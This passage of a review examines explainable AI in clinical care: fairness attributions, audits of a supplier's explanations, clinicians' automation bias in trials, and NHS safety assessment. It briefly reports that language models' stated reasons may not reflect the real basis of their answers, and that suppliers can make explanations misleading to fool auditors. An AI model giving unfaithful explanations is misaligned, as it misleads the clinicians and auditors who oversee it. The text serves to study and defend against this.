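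Suppose that 80% of ill patients in group B have at least two past visits. If the developer lowers the threshold to two for group B only, sensitivity becomes equal between the groups, but the model now uses race, so the attribution for race is no longer zero. Someone who judged the models by the importance of race would prefer the one that misses half the ill patients in group B. There may still be good reasons to reject the second model, such as extra false alarms in group B or legal objections to a rule based on race. A better solution might be an input that depends less on access to the hospital.

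Lawyers distinguish disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of their group, from disparate impact, which means that a seemingly neutral rule harms one group more. A zero attribution for race is some evidence against disparate treatment but none against disparate impact.

In *Explainability for fair machine learning* (2020), Begley, Schwedes and colleagues show the same problem in real data. They trained a model to predict which Americans earn more than $50,000 a year, then retrained it so that its output no longer depended on sex. More than 98% of its predictions on the test data stayed the same. The gap in selection rates between men and women fell only from 0.193 to 0.184, because the retrained model relied more on marital status and family relationship.

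High importance can also be harmless. Suppose a blood marker of heart damage runs higher in men than in women, whether or not they are ill. A hospital tests 100 ill and 100 healthy patients of each sex, first with one cut-off for everyone and then with a separate cut-off for each sex:

| | Women missed | False alarms in women | Men missed | False alarms in men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off | 25 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
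| Separate cut-offs | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Using the patient's sex reduces the errors from 25 to 10 for both sexes and equalizes the odds. Doctors already do something similar when they use a lower hemoglobin cut-off to diagnose anemia in women.

In other cases, a sensitive input is a problem. UTICalc, a tool for estimating a young child's risk of a urinary tract infection, originally used race because it was associated with infection in the data. According to Anderson and Visweswaran, later analysis found that including race encoded racial bias and perpetuated disparities in treatment. High importance for race is a good reason to ask whether race belongs in a model, but answering that question requires evidence about the disease, the labels and the error rates.

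### Explaining the gap itself

Explanations are more useful for fairness when they explain the difference between groups instead of individual predictions. Begley and colleagues adapt Shapley values to do this. Each input j gets a number Φ_j, and these numbers add up to the difference in the model's average output f:

Σ Φ_j = E[f(X) | A = a] − E[f(X) | A = b]

The method also has versions for equalized odds. In the past-visits example, applying it to ill patients would attribute all 30 points to past visits and none to race. The developer would then know which input to investigate.

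A developer can't hide a gap between groups by moving importance from one input to another, because the inputs' contributions still add up to the same total. But that total is the ordinary fairness measure, which an auditor can calculate without an explanation method. The breakdown by input shows which inputs produce the gap in the model, but not whether they should. If group A is older, for example, age may account for a difference in selection rates that is medically justified.

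Begley and colleagues also corrected the model for the income data to nearly equalize selection rates, then broke down the remaining difference by input. In the corrected model, sex and family relationship almost exactly offset the effects of marital status and the other inputs. As in the example with two visit thresholds, the fairer model used the sensitive attribute.

In *Shapley meets Rawls*, Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026) add statistical tests that help separate a real contribution from chance. In census income data, they found that age, hours worked and marital status contributed to unfairness between men and women.

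### What happens when developers make a model fairer

Anderson and Visweswaran tested how explanations change when a developer enforces equalized odds. They used three datasets: urinary infections in feverish children aged two or under, bleeding in patients on blood thinners, and reoffending. For each dataset they trained four kinds of model normally, then again with a penalty for unequal error rates between Black people and everyone else. They ranked the inputs by average SHAP value before and after, and calculated the rank correlation between the two lists:

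| Model | Infection | Reoffending | Bleeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Random forest | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| XGBoost | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Neural network | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.91 |

The paper describes some of these rankings as significantly different, but it tested only whether the old and new rankings were related at all. The infection data had just seven inputs, so even a correlation of 0.93 failed the strictest version of the test. The correlations are more informative, and they suggest that the order changed little in logistic regression and considerably more in the neural network, at least on the two smaller datasets.

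The bleeding results deserve less weight. Only 2.3% of those patients had a major bleed, but the figures for logistic regression are consistent with each other only if about half of the test cases were bleeds. The researchers may have added copies of the rare cases to balance the data. If copies of the same patient ended up in both the training and test sets, that could explain why the other three models reached an AUROC of 0.99 or higher.

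The infection results show how little a ranking of inputs reveals about fairness. The researchers measured unfairness as the larger of two gaps between the groups, one in sensitivity and one in false-alarm rate. It ranged from 0.294 to 0.536 in the original models and from 0.033 to 0.159 in the corrected ones, falling by at least 13 percentage points in every model. Yet for logistic regression, the rankings before and after correction had a correlation of 0.96, which with seven inputs means that two neighboring inputs swapped places and the other five didn't move. Someone comparing the two rankings couldn't have told that one model was much fairer.

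The fairness measure can also be misleading by itself. When the researchers enforced equalized odds, the infection network's sensitivity fell from 0.529 to 0.0145. The published figures fit a test set with 138 infected children, of whom the original network found 73 and the corrected one found 2. A model that flags almost nobody has similar error rates in both groups, but it misses almost every infection. An auditor should look at each group's sensitivity and false-alarm rate as well as the differences between groups.

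A model that computes something different should have a different explanation, so a change in the explanation isn't necessarily a fault. Anderson and Visweswaran worry that clinicians may hesitate to rely on a model whose explanations change. A hospital could reduce this hesitation by telling clinicians what changed and showing them the new error rates.

### Explanations that are worse for some groups

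A model may treat two groups equally well while its explanations are less accurate for one of them. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a model misdiagnoses a man and a woman with identical symptoms. The explanation for the woman's diagnosis exposes the mistake, so her doctor catches it, while the explanation for the man's highlights plausible symptoms and his doctor accepts the diagnosis.

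In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) looked for differences of this kind in four datasets, including one of 21,139 intensive care patients. They measured fidelity, or how closely a simple explanatory model reproduces the original model's output. When LIME explained predictions of death in intensive care, fidelity differed between the sexes by only 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points.

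The largest fidelity gap in the intensive care data was 8.1 AUROC points, between men and women, for a small decision tree that imitated a logistic regression. The regression's own AUROC differed by only 3.6 points between the two groups. The paper's most striking figure, a shortfall of 21 points for one group compared with the average, comes from data on law students, not patients. The group with the worst explanations was not always the minority.

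SHAP showed no gap between patient groups when it used all the inputs. This follows from completeness and doesn't mean the individual scores are equally reliable for each group. Gaps appeared when the researchers limited the number of inputs, as developers often do to keep an explanation short. Training the explanatory models to do better on badly served groups reduced some gaps but did not eliminate them.

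These gaps matter to an auditor who judges a model by a simpler imitation of it. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that

gap(E) − gap(B) = mean error in group 1 − mean error in group 2

Here B is the original model, E is the imitation, and each gap is the difference in selection rates between the groups. A patient's error is E's output minus B's. Suppose the original flags 20% of group 1 and 30% of group 2, but the imitation flags 20% of both. The mean errors are 0 and −10 percentage points, and the imitation shows no gap although the original has a 10-point one. To find these errors, the auditor has to run the original model on both groups, and those results already show the gap.

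Dhaini and colleagues applied six attribution methods to five small language models, partly using pairs of sentences that differed only in words such as "he" and "she". All the methods could show significant gender differences in the faithfulness, stability and complexity of their explanations, even when the models were trained on balanced data. The tasks were identifying gender, detecting stereotypes and predicting reoffending. Gendered words mattered directly to most of these predictions, but they often wouldn't matter directly to a diagnosis.

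Explanations written by large language models can add further differences between groups. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five models turn SHAP values into short explanations for people who had received an unfavorable decision about credit, work or education. The researchers told the models each person's true group, withheld it, or replaced it with another, keeping everything else the same.

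The narratives were less faithful for some groups because those groups more often had input values that prompted plausible but false statements. A more faithful language model removed this difference. Stating the person's group caused separate problems, such as a more negative tone or less explanation for groups that have historically faced discrimination. Withholding the group mostly solved these problems. Withholding it is harder in medicine because, as Van den Bulck and colleagues note, an explanation may need the patient's age or sex to be meaningful.

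*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that the quality of models' justifications varies with the demographic group of the person concerned. The variation appeared without any cue about which answer the user wanted, so flattery of the user can't explain it.

There is less direct evidence about patients than it may appear. Popoola and Sheppard cite Begley and colleagues for the finding that SHAP and LIME are less faithful for minority patients, but Begley and colleagues studied the fairness of models, using income and reoffending data. The intensive care results are more directly relevant, and most of the gaps between patient groups in those results are small.

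Popoola and Sheppard define a fair explanation as one whose distribution doesn't depend on the group once the relevant inputs are fixed:

P(E | X_rel = x, A = a) = P(E | X_rel = x, A = b)

In this formula, E is the explanation and X_rel is the set of relevant inputs, which excludes the group and its proxies. A model that uses past visits passes if they count as relevant, because any two patients with the same number of visits get the same explanation, but it may fail if they count as a proxy. Somebody has to decide which they are before applying the formula, and the model can have a 30-point gap in sensitivity between patient groups whatever they decide.

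### XAudit's formal audit

Some questions about a sensitive input can be answered with guarantees. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) describes an audit in which a supplier keeps its model secret but answers queries. The auditor invents a patient record and sends it to the supplier, who returns the model's prediction and an explanation. The auditor then either sends another record or stops and gives a verdict.

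The audit tests feature sensitivity, which is different from the sensitivity of a medical test. Take two records that are identical except for one input, such as race. If the model gives them different predictions, the pair is responsive. Let s be the share of all possible pairs that are responsive. An (ε, δ)-auditor has to meet two conditions:

- If s > ε, the auditor answers "yes, the model is sensitive to this input" with a probability of at least 1 − δ.
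- If s = 0, the auditor always answers "no".

If s is above zero but no higher than ε, the definition promises nothing.

The simplest method is to test random pairs until one is responsive or the auditor has tested enough. If more than a share ε of pairs are responsive, the chance of finding none in n random pairs is less than (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the auditor needs 0.99ⁿ to be at most 0.05, which takes 299 pairs, or about 600 runs of the model. If none of those pairs is responsive, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that race changes the prediction in no more than 1% of pairs.

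Explanations can reduce the number of queries, depending on the type of model. In this table, d is the number of inputs:

| Model | Explanation supplied | Queries in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Any | None | Order of (1/ε) log(1/δ) pairs |
| Linear | Counterfactual | 1 |
| Linear | Anchor | Order of d log(1/ε) |
| Decision tree | Path through the tree | Order of the number of nodes |

An auditor can check whether a linear model gives any weight to race by comparing a patient's record with its counterfactual, the nearest record that gets the opposite prediction. A linear model adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold, so the smallest change that crosses the threshold alters each input in proportion to its weight. If race is the same in both records, its weight is zero. One counterfactual query is enough, but the auditor has to know that the model is linear. This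 reasoning also treats every input as a continuous number, so the nearest record might have a value of 0.3 for a yes-or-no input.

An anchor is a range of inputs for which the prediction always or nearly always stays the same. In the worst case, the auditor learns nothing from it beyond the prediction. Typical anchors helped more, and on one income dataset they cut the number of queries by more than half.

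For trees, the auditor follows one path after another until the input appears. A tree for the income data had 1,158 nodes, but the auditor needed 10 queries on average to find that it used gender, compared with 160 for random testing. These averages come from trees that did use the input, and to show that a tree never uses it, the auditor may have to explore the whole tree. A tree can also split on race but reach the same prediction on both sides, so race appears in the path without affecting the result.

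### Why feature sensitivity isn't fairness

An auditor who checks whether the past-visits model uses race will correctly answer "no", even though the model misses 50% of ill patients in group B and 20% in group A. If the auditor checks whether the heart marker model with separate cut-offs uses sex, the correct answer is "yes", even though the separate cut-offs reduce mistakes for both sexes.

Feature sensitivity depends only on the model, so an auditor can test it with invented records and without knowing who is ill. Fairness measures also depend on the patients. At a hospital where ill patients in both groups visit equally often, the same past-visits model would have equal sensitivity in both groups. To establish whether this is true at a new hospital, an auditor needs outcomes for enough of that hospital's own patients in each group, because the model alone does not provide this information.

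### Checking explanations from a supplier

XAudit's guarantees assume that the supplier answers truthfully. A supplier may have reasons not to, and research has shown that explanations can be made misleading. Yadav and colleagues write that the auditor cannot detect it if every answer comes from a different model. They suggest that the supplier give the model to a trusted third party, who answers the queries instead.

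If the predictions are genuine but the explanations may be false, the auditor can test some of the explanations. To test an anchor, the auditor samples records within the stated range and counts how many get the stated prediction. With n samples, the chance that the measured share is off by Δ or more is at most 2e^(−2nΔ²). The auditor therefore needs about 18,400 samples to be 95% sure of an anchor's accuracy to within one percentage point, compared with 299 pairs to test race directly. So Yadav and colleagues advise auditors who expect false answers to test pairs and ignore the anchors.

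An auditor can easily check whether a counterfactual record changes the prediction by submitting it to the model. It's much harder to confirm that no record closer to the original would also change the prediction.

Explanations are harder to check when auditors can't choose their own queries. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) consider an auditor who receives only a random sample of cases, each with its prediction and explanation. Each explanation is a simple rule that is supposed to match the model within a small region around one patient. To check the rule, the auditor needs other patients in the same region. If the region covers one patient in a million, a sample of 100,000 will probably contain no others.

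Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of cases an audit needs grows as the regions shrink, and note that the regions are often extremely small when a model has many inputs. They conclude that a trustworthy audit requires more access to the model. Their result covers methods such as LIME and anchors but not SHAP, which doesn't define a region. A hospital that can run the software on records it chooses can audit explanations more easily, because it can create patient records within the region.

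Cryptography can provide some assurance while the model stays secret. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the supplier first publishes a commitment, a string of characters that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. For each query, the supplier returns a prediction, a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. Both sides contribute to the random numbers that LIME uses, so the supplier can't choose a convenient sample.

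In tests on three standard datasets, the system took at most 1.5 minutes to produce a proof for a neural network and 0.12 seconds to check it. A 1.5-minute wait would be too slow for many bedside alerts but fast enough for an audit. The proof guarantees that the explanation came from the committed model and that the supplier ran LIME correctly. For the past-visits model, it would confirm that LIME gave race a weight at or near zero, even though the model would miss half of the ill patients in group B.

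## Whether explanations help clinicians catch errors

Hospitals count on clinicians to catch a model's mistakes, and FDA guidance calls for transparent logic partly to make that possible, according to University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. But a clinician sees one patient, one output and perhaps one explanation, often with little time, while an auditor can run the model on thousands of invented records.

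The argument that explanations make this human check work has four steps:

1. When the model is wrong, the explanation reveals the fault.
2. The clinician notices the fault and understands it.
3. The clinician overrides the advice.
4. The patient gets better care as a result.

If each of the four steps succeeded 70% of the time, explanations would lead to better care in only 24 of every 100 cases of wrong advice (0.7⁴ = 0.24), and clinicians would have caught some of those 24 errors without an explanation. Explanations can also cause harm by persuading a clinician to accept wrong advice or reject correct advice.

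### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measured it in 27 radiologists. The radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

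Real products are wrong much less often than this simulated one, and the readings had no consequences for patients, so the effect could be quite different in size on a real ward. The bias may also extend to advice from humans. Sánchez cites another experiment in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

Software can also mislead clinicians by failing to flag a problem. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. An explanation attached to a flag can't help in these cases, because there is no flag.

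### Explanations adjusted to please doctors

Explanations often fail to show how a model reached its answer. A heatmap can look normal even when the model uses a shortcut. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* found that a language model's stated reasons may not be the ones behind its answer. Developers can make the problem worse by adjusting explanations until doctors approve of them.

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients. The explanations use an extension of Shapley values that also scores pairs of inputs. Three experts reviewed the explanations, and the researchers added constraints to make them agree with medical knowledge.

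In one case, staff cut a patient's lunchtime insulin from 6 units to 3, and the patient's blood glucose after lunch rose from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. The original explanation listed this as a reason to lower the next dose, which makes no medical sense, while the constrained explanation listed it as a reason to raise the dose.

The constraints apply only to the explanation, not to the network that calculates the dose. If the original explanation was a bad estimate of the network's reasoning, the constraints may have corrected it. But if the network did lower the dose for the reason shown in the original explanation, the constraints hid a dangerous error from the doctors. The main evidence for adding the constraints is that experts agreed more with the new explanations, which they would do in either case.

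### A biased model with an obvious explanation

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested what happens when the explanation does reveal the fault. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely three causes were: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

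The clinicians first assessed two patients without AI, with a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. They then assessed six patients with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. Of the clinicians, 226 were randomly assigned to receive heatmaps as well. One biased model predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, and its heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

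| Change from baseline accuracy (percentage points) | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Each clinician made nine judgments with biased advice, so an 11.3 percentage point loss in accuracy is about one extra mistake per clinician. The heatmaps reduced the loss by 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), which was not statistically significant. They may have helped somewhat, but even a 7.2-point benefit would be less than two thirds of the loss.

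According to The Hospitalist, most of the loss without heatmaps was in specificity, meaning that clinicians diagnosed conditions the patients didn't have. Jabbour told the outlet that the team had meant the explanations to be obvious and expected participants to notice the fault and stop relying on the model.

This is strong evidence against assuming that a bedside clinician will catch a fault in a heatmap. It is weaker evidence about radiologists, who look at X-rays all day, and it comes from an online survey. But Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a study of 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions. Neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numerical scores reduced the radiologists' reliance on wrong suggestions. The researchers had designed the explanations by hand.

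### Attention and understanding

Clinicians may not examine an AI's explanation closely when its advice is unsafe. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* describes an experiment in a simulated intensive care unit. Doctors examined six mannequin patients with sepsis, and an experimenter playing the nurse asked them to prescribe fluids and drugs to support blood pressure. Ud Din and colleagues report that the doctors paid no more attention to the explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

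Clinicians can also misjudge how well they understand an explanation. In a study of 27 ophthalmologists and six kinds of AI output, the doctors often thought they understood the output better than they did. Ud Din and colleagues rate the study as having a low risk of bias. A questionnaire that asks users whether an explanation is clear is therefore a poor test of whether they understand it.

The kind of explanation also affects which errors a clinician can notice. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* tested three kinds with radiologists who were judging how far a cancer had spread. One kind let them find mistakes about individual lesions, but not evaluate how the system used those lesions to assign a cancer stage. The kind that followed clinical reasoning most closely produced the strongest trust, which is useful only if the system is reliable.

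*Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and Saria, 2024) found that the type of explanation affected doctors' performance and trust even when the doctors were unaware of it. Local explanations boxed the suspicious area of a chest X-ray, while global ones showed example images of the diagnosis (illustrated in RSNA's *AI influences diagnostic decisions*). The 220 physicians in the study trusted the boxes more, whether or not the advice was right.

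### From doubt to overriding

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each. In two of them, explanations of wrong advice lowered clinicians' trust or understanding of the AI. Lower trust doesn't show that the explanations helped clinicians catch errors, because a clinician can distrust advice and still follow it.

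Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, measured both trust and behavior. They gave 59 nurses and 9 physicians 21 short cases each, with AI recommendations that were wrong slightly more than half the time. Participants trusted the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less than the right ones on a seven-point scale. They still accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%), compared with 84% of the right ones. The participants came from an online panel and nobody independently checked their credentials, so the exact rates deserve little weight.

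Doctors may also fail to override an AI when outcomes contradict it. In an experiment reported in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), 105 physicians decided whether to give an experimental drug to each of 60 fictitious patients. An AI labeled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered in both groups. The physicians learned each outcome immediately.

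The doctors treated 89% of the patients labeled "high" and 56% of those labeled "low". At those rates, about 65% of the first group and 48% of the second would recover, so the label would seem right because the doctors had acted on it. They could have detected this by comparing only the treated patients in each group. Instead, they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating was 50 for both.

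Training doesn't reliably prevent clinicians from being misled by incorrect AI suggestions. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Those who received language-model suggestions with planted errors reasoned less accurately than those who received suggestions without them. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped.

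### Citations as explanations

A language model can cite sources for its answer, and a doctor can check them. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with CORA, a system that retrieves passages from dermatology guidelines and textbooks. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answer and its sources, rated whether each source supported the answer, and gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones.

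An average like this can hide a growing problem with wrong advice, so Chanda and colleagues also report two rates:

relative AI reliance = (wrong first answers changed to the AI's right answer) / (all wrong first answers where the AI was right)

relative self-reliance = (right first answers kept) / (all right first answers where the AI was wrong)

Someone who always follows the AI scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse. The physicians scored about 64% and 65%. These rates varied greatly with how they had judged the sources:

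| | At least one source judged supportive | No source judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Relative self-reliance | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The physicians gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought a source supported a wrong one, but they nearly always kept their own answer when they saw no such support. Chanda and colleagues point out that no source could truly have supported a wrong answer. A passage about the right disease or drug can look like support without settling the question.

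These numbers are small. The study had 48 cases in which the doctor was right and the AI wrong, and measuring relative self-reliance to within five percentage points would take about 350. The researchers also didn't control which sources looked supportive. The doctors rated the sources after seeing the answer, so some may have found a source supportive because the answer had already convinced them. The study also had no group without citations. It therefore doesn't establish that the citations caused the errors, but it shows that asking doctors to check the sources is not enough to prevent them.

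### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

The most encouraging experiment on written explanations comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). In it, 101 American radiologists diagnosed the same 20 published cases, each from a short description and a CT or MRI scan. One group worked without AI, and the other three received advice from GPT-4, a rather old model by 2026. Of these three, one group saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, one saw a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, and one saw a diagnosis with a chain of thought.

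| | Bare answer | Ranked list | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' gain over no AI (percentage points) | 5.0 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Accuracy of GPT-4's first diagnosis | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

Only the chain-of-thought group did significantly better than the group without AI. It did 7.2 points better than the group given only the model's answer (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors.

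Differences in GPT-4's own accuracy may be another cause. As the second row of the table shows, it got 16 of the 20 cases right when it wrote out its reasoning and 15 when it gave only an answer. The extra correct answer could raise the accuracy of radiologists who follow the advice by up to 5 percentage points.

The third row counts more directly against their conclusion. If reading the reasoning helped radiologists catch errors, those who saw it should have followed wrong advice less often than those who saw only the answer, but the two rates were about the same. The reasoning does look much better than the ranked list in this respect. It also seems to have persuaded radiologists to accept right diagnoses more often than the bare answer did, 91% to 94% of the time compared with 81% to 90%. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so following it more often would have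 raised their scores.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the explanation from the model's accuracy. The chain of thought still had an advantage over the bare answer after they adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. When they kept only cases in which all three formats were equally right or wrong, accuracy was 94.0% with the chain of thought and 89.6% with the bare answer, which was not a significant difference.

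The published percentages are consistent with a set of eight matched cases. Radiologists with AI got about 90% to 96% of them right, depending on the format, so these cases provide little evidence about wrong advice. A better test would give every group the same AI diagnoses, many of them wrong, and vary only the explanation.

### Good advice with a faulty explanation

An explanation can also be wrong when the advice is right. He et al. tested this with eight doctors. In the main study, the doctors chose insulin doses for 40 cases, first alone, then with the AI's dose, and finally with both the dose and its explanation. Their doses differed from an expert panel's by an average of 1.14 units alone, 1.01 with the AI's dose, and 0.89 with both the dose and the explanation.

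Doctors were more accurate when they saw an explanation with the AI's dose than when they saw the dose alone, but the gain was not statistically significant. Practice may account for some of the gain, because the doctors saw the same cases each time, at least a week apart. Junior doctors were significantly more accurate with the full system than alone. Senior doctors' accuracy hardly changed, but both groups became more confident.

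For ten cases, the researchers secretly replaced the explanation with a false one. They shuffled the contributions among the inputs, so that a reason to raise the dose might be attributed to the wrong measurement, and had experts confirm that the new explanations were medically implausible. They did not change the AI's dose. The system's benefit, scored on accuracy and confidence together, shrank and in some cases reversed, especially for junior doctors.

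A study of eight doctors and ten cases is too small to establish how large this effect is, but it does suggest that the doctors read the explanations and reacted to their content. It is sensible to doubt a dose when the reasons given for it are absurd, but this means that a reliable model will lose some of its value if its explanation method is poor.

### Better care

Even a correct override helps only if the clinician's alternative is better for the patient. None of the 51 studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed measured patient outcomes, and only four took place in real or nearly real clinical practice. In one of those four, 45 emergency physicians did not change their diagnoses after receiving predictions and Grad-CAM heatmaps for chest X-rays of patients with suspected COVID-19. Another reported a significant improvement in diagnosis at three centers.

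Research on portable and bedside imaging offers even less evidence. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* found that only 2 of 20 studies showed clinicians any explanation, and none tested whether clinicians understood it or whether it changed a decision.

AI can help patients even without evidence that its explanations help clinicians catch errors. Sánchez reviews a Swedish trial of 105,934 women in which AI-supported mammogram reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and reduced the workload by 44%. The trial tested the whole system, so its results don't show what any explanation contributed. Sánchez suggests that AI works well in such tasks because clinicians can easily check a flagged spot, whereas checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly.

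### Which designs help, and whom

In the review by Ud Din and colleagues, 25 of the 33 studies that measured clinicians' understanding reported a benefit from explanations, as did 24 of the 33 that measured trust. Only 11 of the 51 studies considered safety, and six tested it, for instance by including cases with deliberately incorrect AI classifications. Two of the six found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results.

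Two designs helped, and both make the clinician compare possibilities. One, called "frictional" AI, shows similar past cases instead of a heatmap. It raised the accuracy of 16 clinicians from 78.8% to 80.9%. The other, a "judicial" design, presents the evidence for and against a diagnosis. Among 10 clinicians, it improved accuracy and how well their trust matched the AI's reliability. These results are promising, but the groups were very small, and a larger trial could easily find less benefit.

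Some evidence also supports explanations based on medical concepts. In one study, seven radiologists scored prostate MRI scans more accurately with interactive explanations of this kind. In another, heatmaps didn't help ten radiologists detect prostate lesions. The studies differed in other ways, and neither shows that concept-based explanations help clinicians reject wrong advice.

Heatmaps have the weakest case as a safeguard. When 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans, the AI's prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a heatmap raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain. Of the decisions they changed because of the heatmaps, 31% were changes for the worse or otherwise incorrect. In a breast cancer study of 28 clinicians, accuracy fell as the researchers added more explanation.

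The larger studies also had mixed results. Jackson and colleagues found 13 that tested whether explanations improved clinicians' performance. Explanations improved performance in five, had no effect in six and worsened it in two. In three studies, explanations made wrong advice more harmful.

Less experienced clinicians often have the most to gain, as the junior doctors did in the insulin study. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* states a similar finding in its title, but only for correct advice. Jackson and colleagues cite two studies in which experts were less likely than others to follow wrong advice, and another in which only experts benefited from explanations when the AI was uncertain. If a hospital gives explained advice to its most junior staff, they may therefore improve the most on average but be the least able to catch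 the remaining errors.

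## What a clinical safety assessment needs

Clinicians often miss a model's errors even when they are shown an explanation, so a hospital needs to find the dangerous errors before using the software in patient care. Safety engineers start by listing hazards, the ways a system could contribute to harm. They estimate how likely and how severe each one is, add controls, gather evidence that the controls work, and keep monitoring the system after release.

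The British National Health Service (NHS) has two safety standards for software: DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organizations that use it. Both require a hazard log, which records each hazard and its controls, and a safety case, which is the argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Neither defines how explanations of an AI model should count as evidence. Gigiu (2025), in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, proposes the Explainability-Enabled Clinical Safety Framework (ECSF) to fill this gap. It has five checkpoints, each requiring its own kind of explanation as evidence. The right-hand column below lists what that evidence can't establish.

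| Checkpoint | Explanation to file | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | Ranking of inputs over all patients | Hazards outside the model's inputs |
| Validation and verification | SHAP or LIME results for single patients | Whether the predictions are right |
| Clinical evaluation | Heatmaps or reasons that clinicians review | Whether clinicians catch errors |
| Risk control and safety justification | Summary that links findings to risks | How much risk remains |
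| Surveillance after release | Changes in explanations over time | Whether patients come to harm |

Gigiu illustrates the framework with a simulated early-warning system for sepsis. SHAP values show that the model relies heavily on age and white blood cell count and too little on lactate and breathing rate, so it might miss patients with unusual symptoms. The developers record this risk in the hazard log, retrain the model on augmented data, and file new SHAP and LIME results that look more balanced.

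The example shows how to document evidence. It doesn't test whether any patient benefits, and Gigiu acknowledges that nobody has tried the framework in a working NHS service. It also doesn't close the hazard. To do that, the developers would have to measure the model's sensitivity in patients with unusual symptoms before and after retraining, because a model's SHAP values can become more evenly spread while it still misses just as many of these patients. Gigiu likewise describes explanations as "corroborative rather than conclusive".

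### Listing hazards

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) used real records for a hazard analysis of the AI Clinician, a program that recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. They drew on expert opinion and the medical literature to define four dangerous decisions, such as giving the maximum dose of vasopressors to a patient whose blood pressure is already high.

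Writing this list required knowledge of sepsis, but not of how the program works. An explanation is probably most useful to a safety assessment when it reveals hazards that nobody had thought of, as the graphs of the pneumonia model did for chest pain.

Explainability can't reveal a hazard that is missing from the model's inputs. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* gives the example of fluid loss that no electronic record captures. Software without this information may recommend more fluid even when any clinician at the bedside can see that the patient already has too much. Other hazards arise from how staff and software interact, such as when an alert goes to a nurse whose shift has just ended.

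### Estimating likelihood and severity

Festor and colleagues counted how often each dangerous situation arose among 984,269 decision points in intensive care records, and what the doctors then did:

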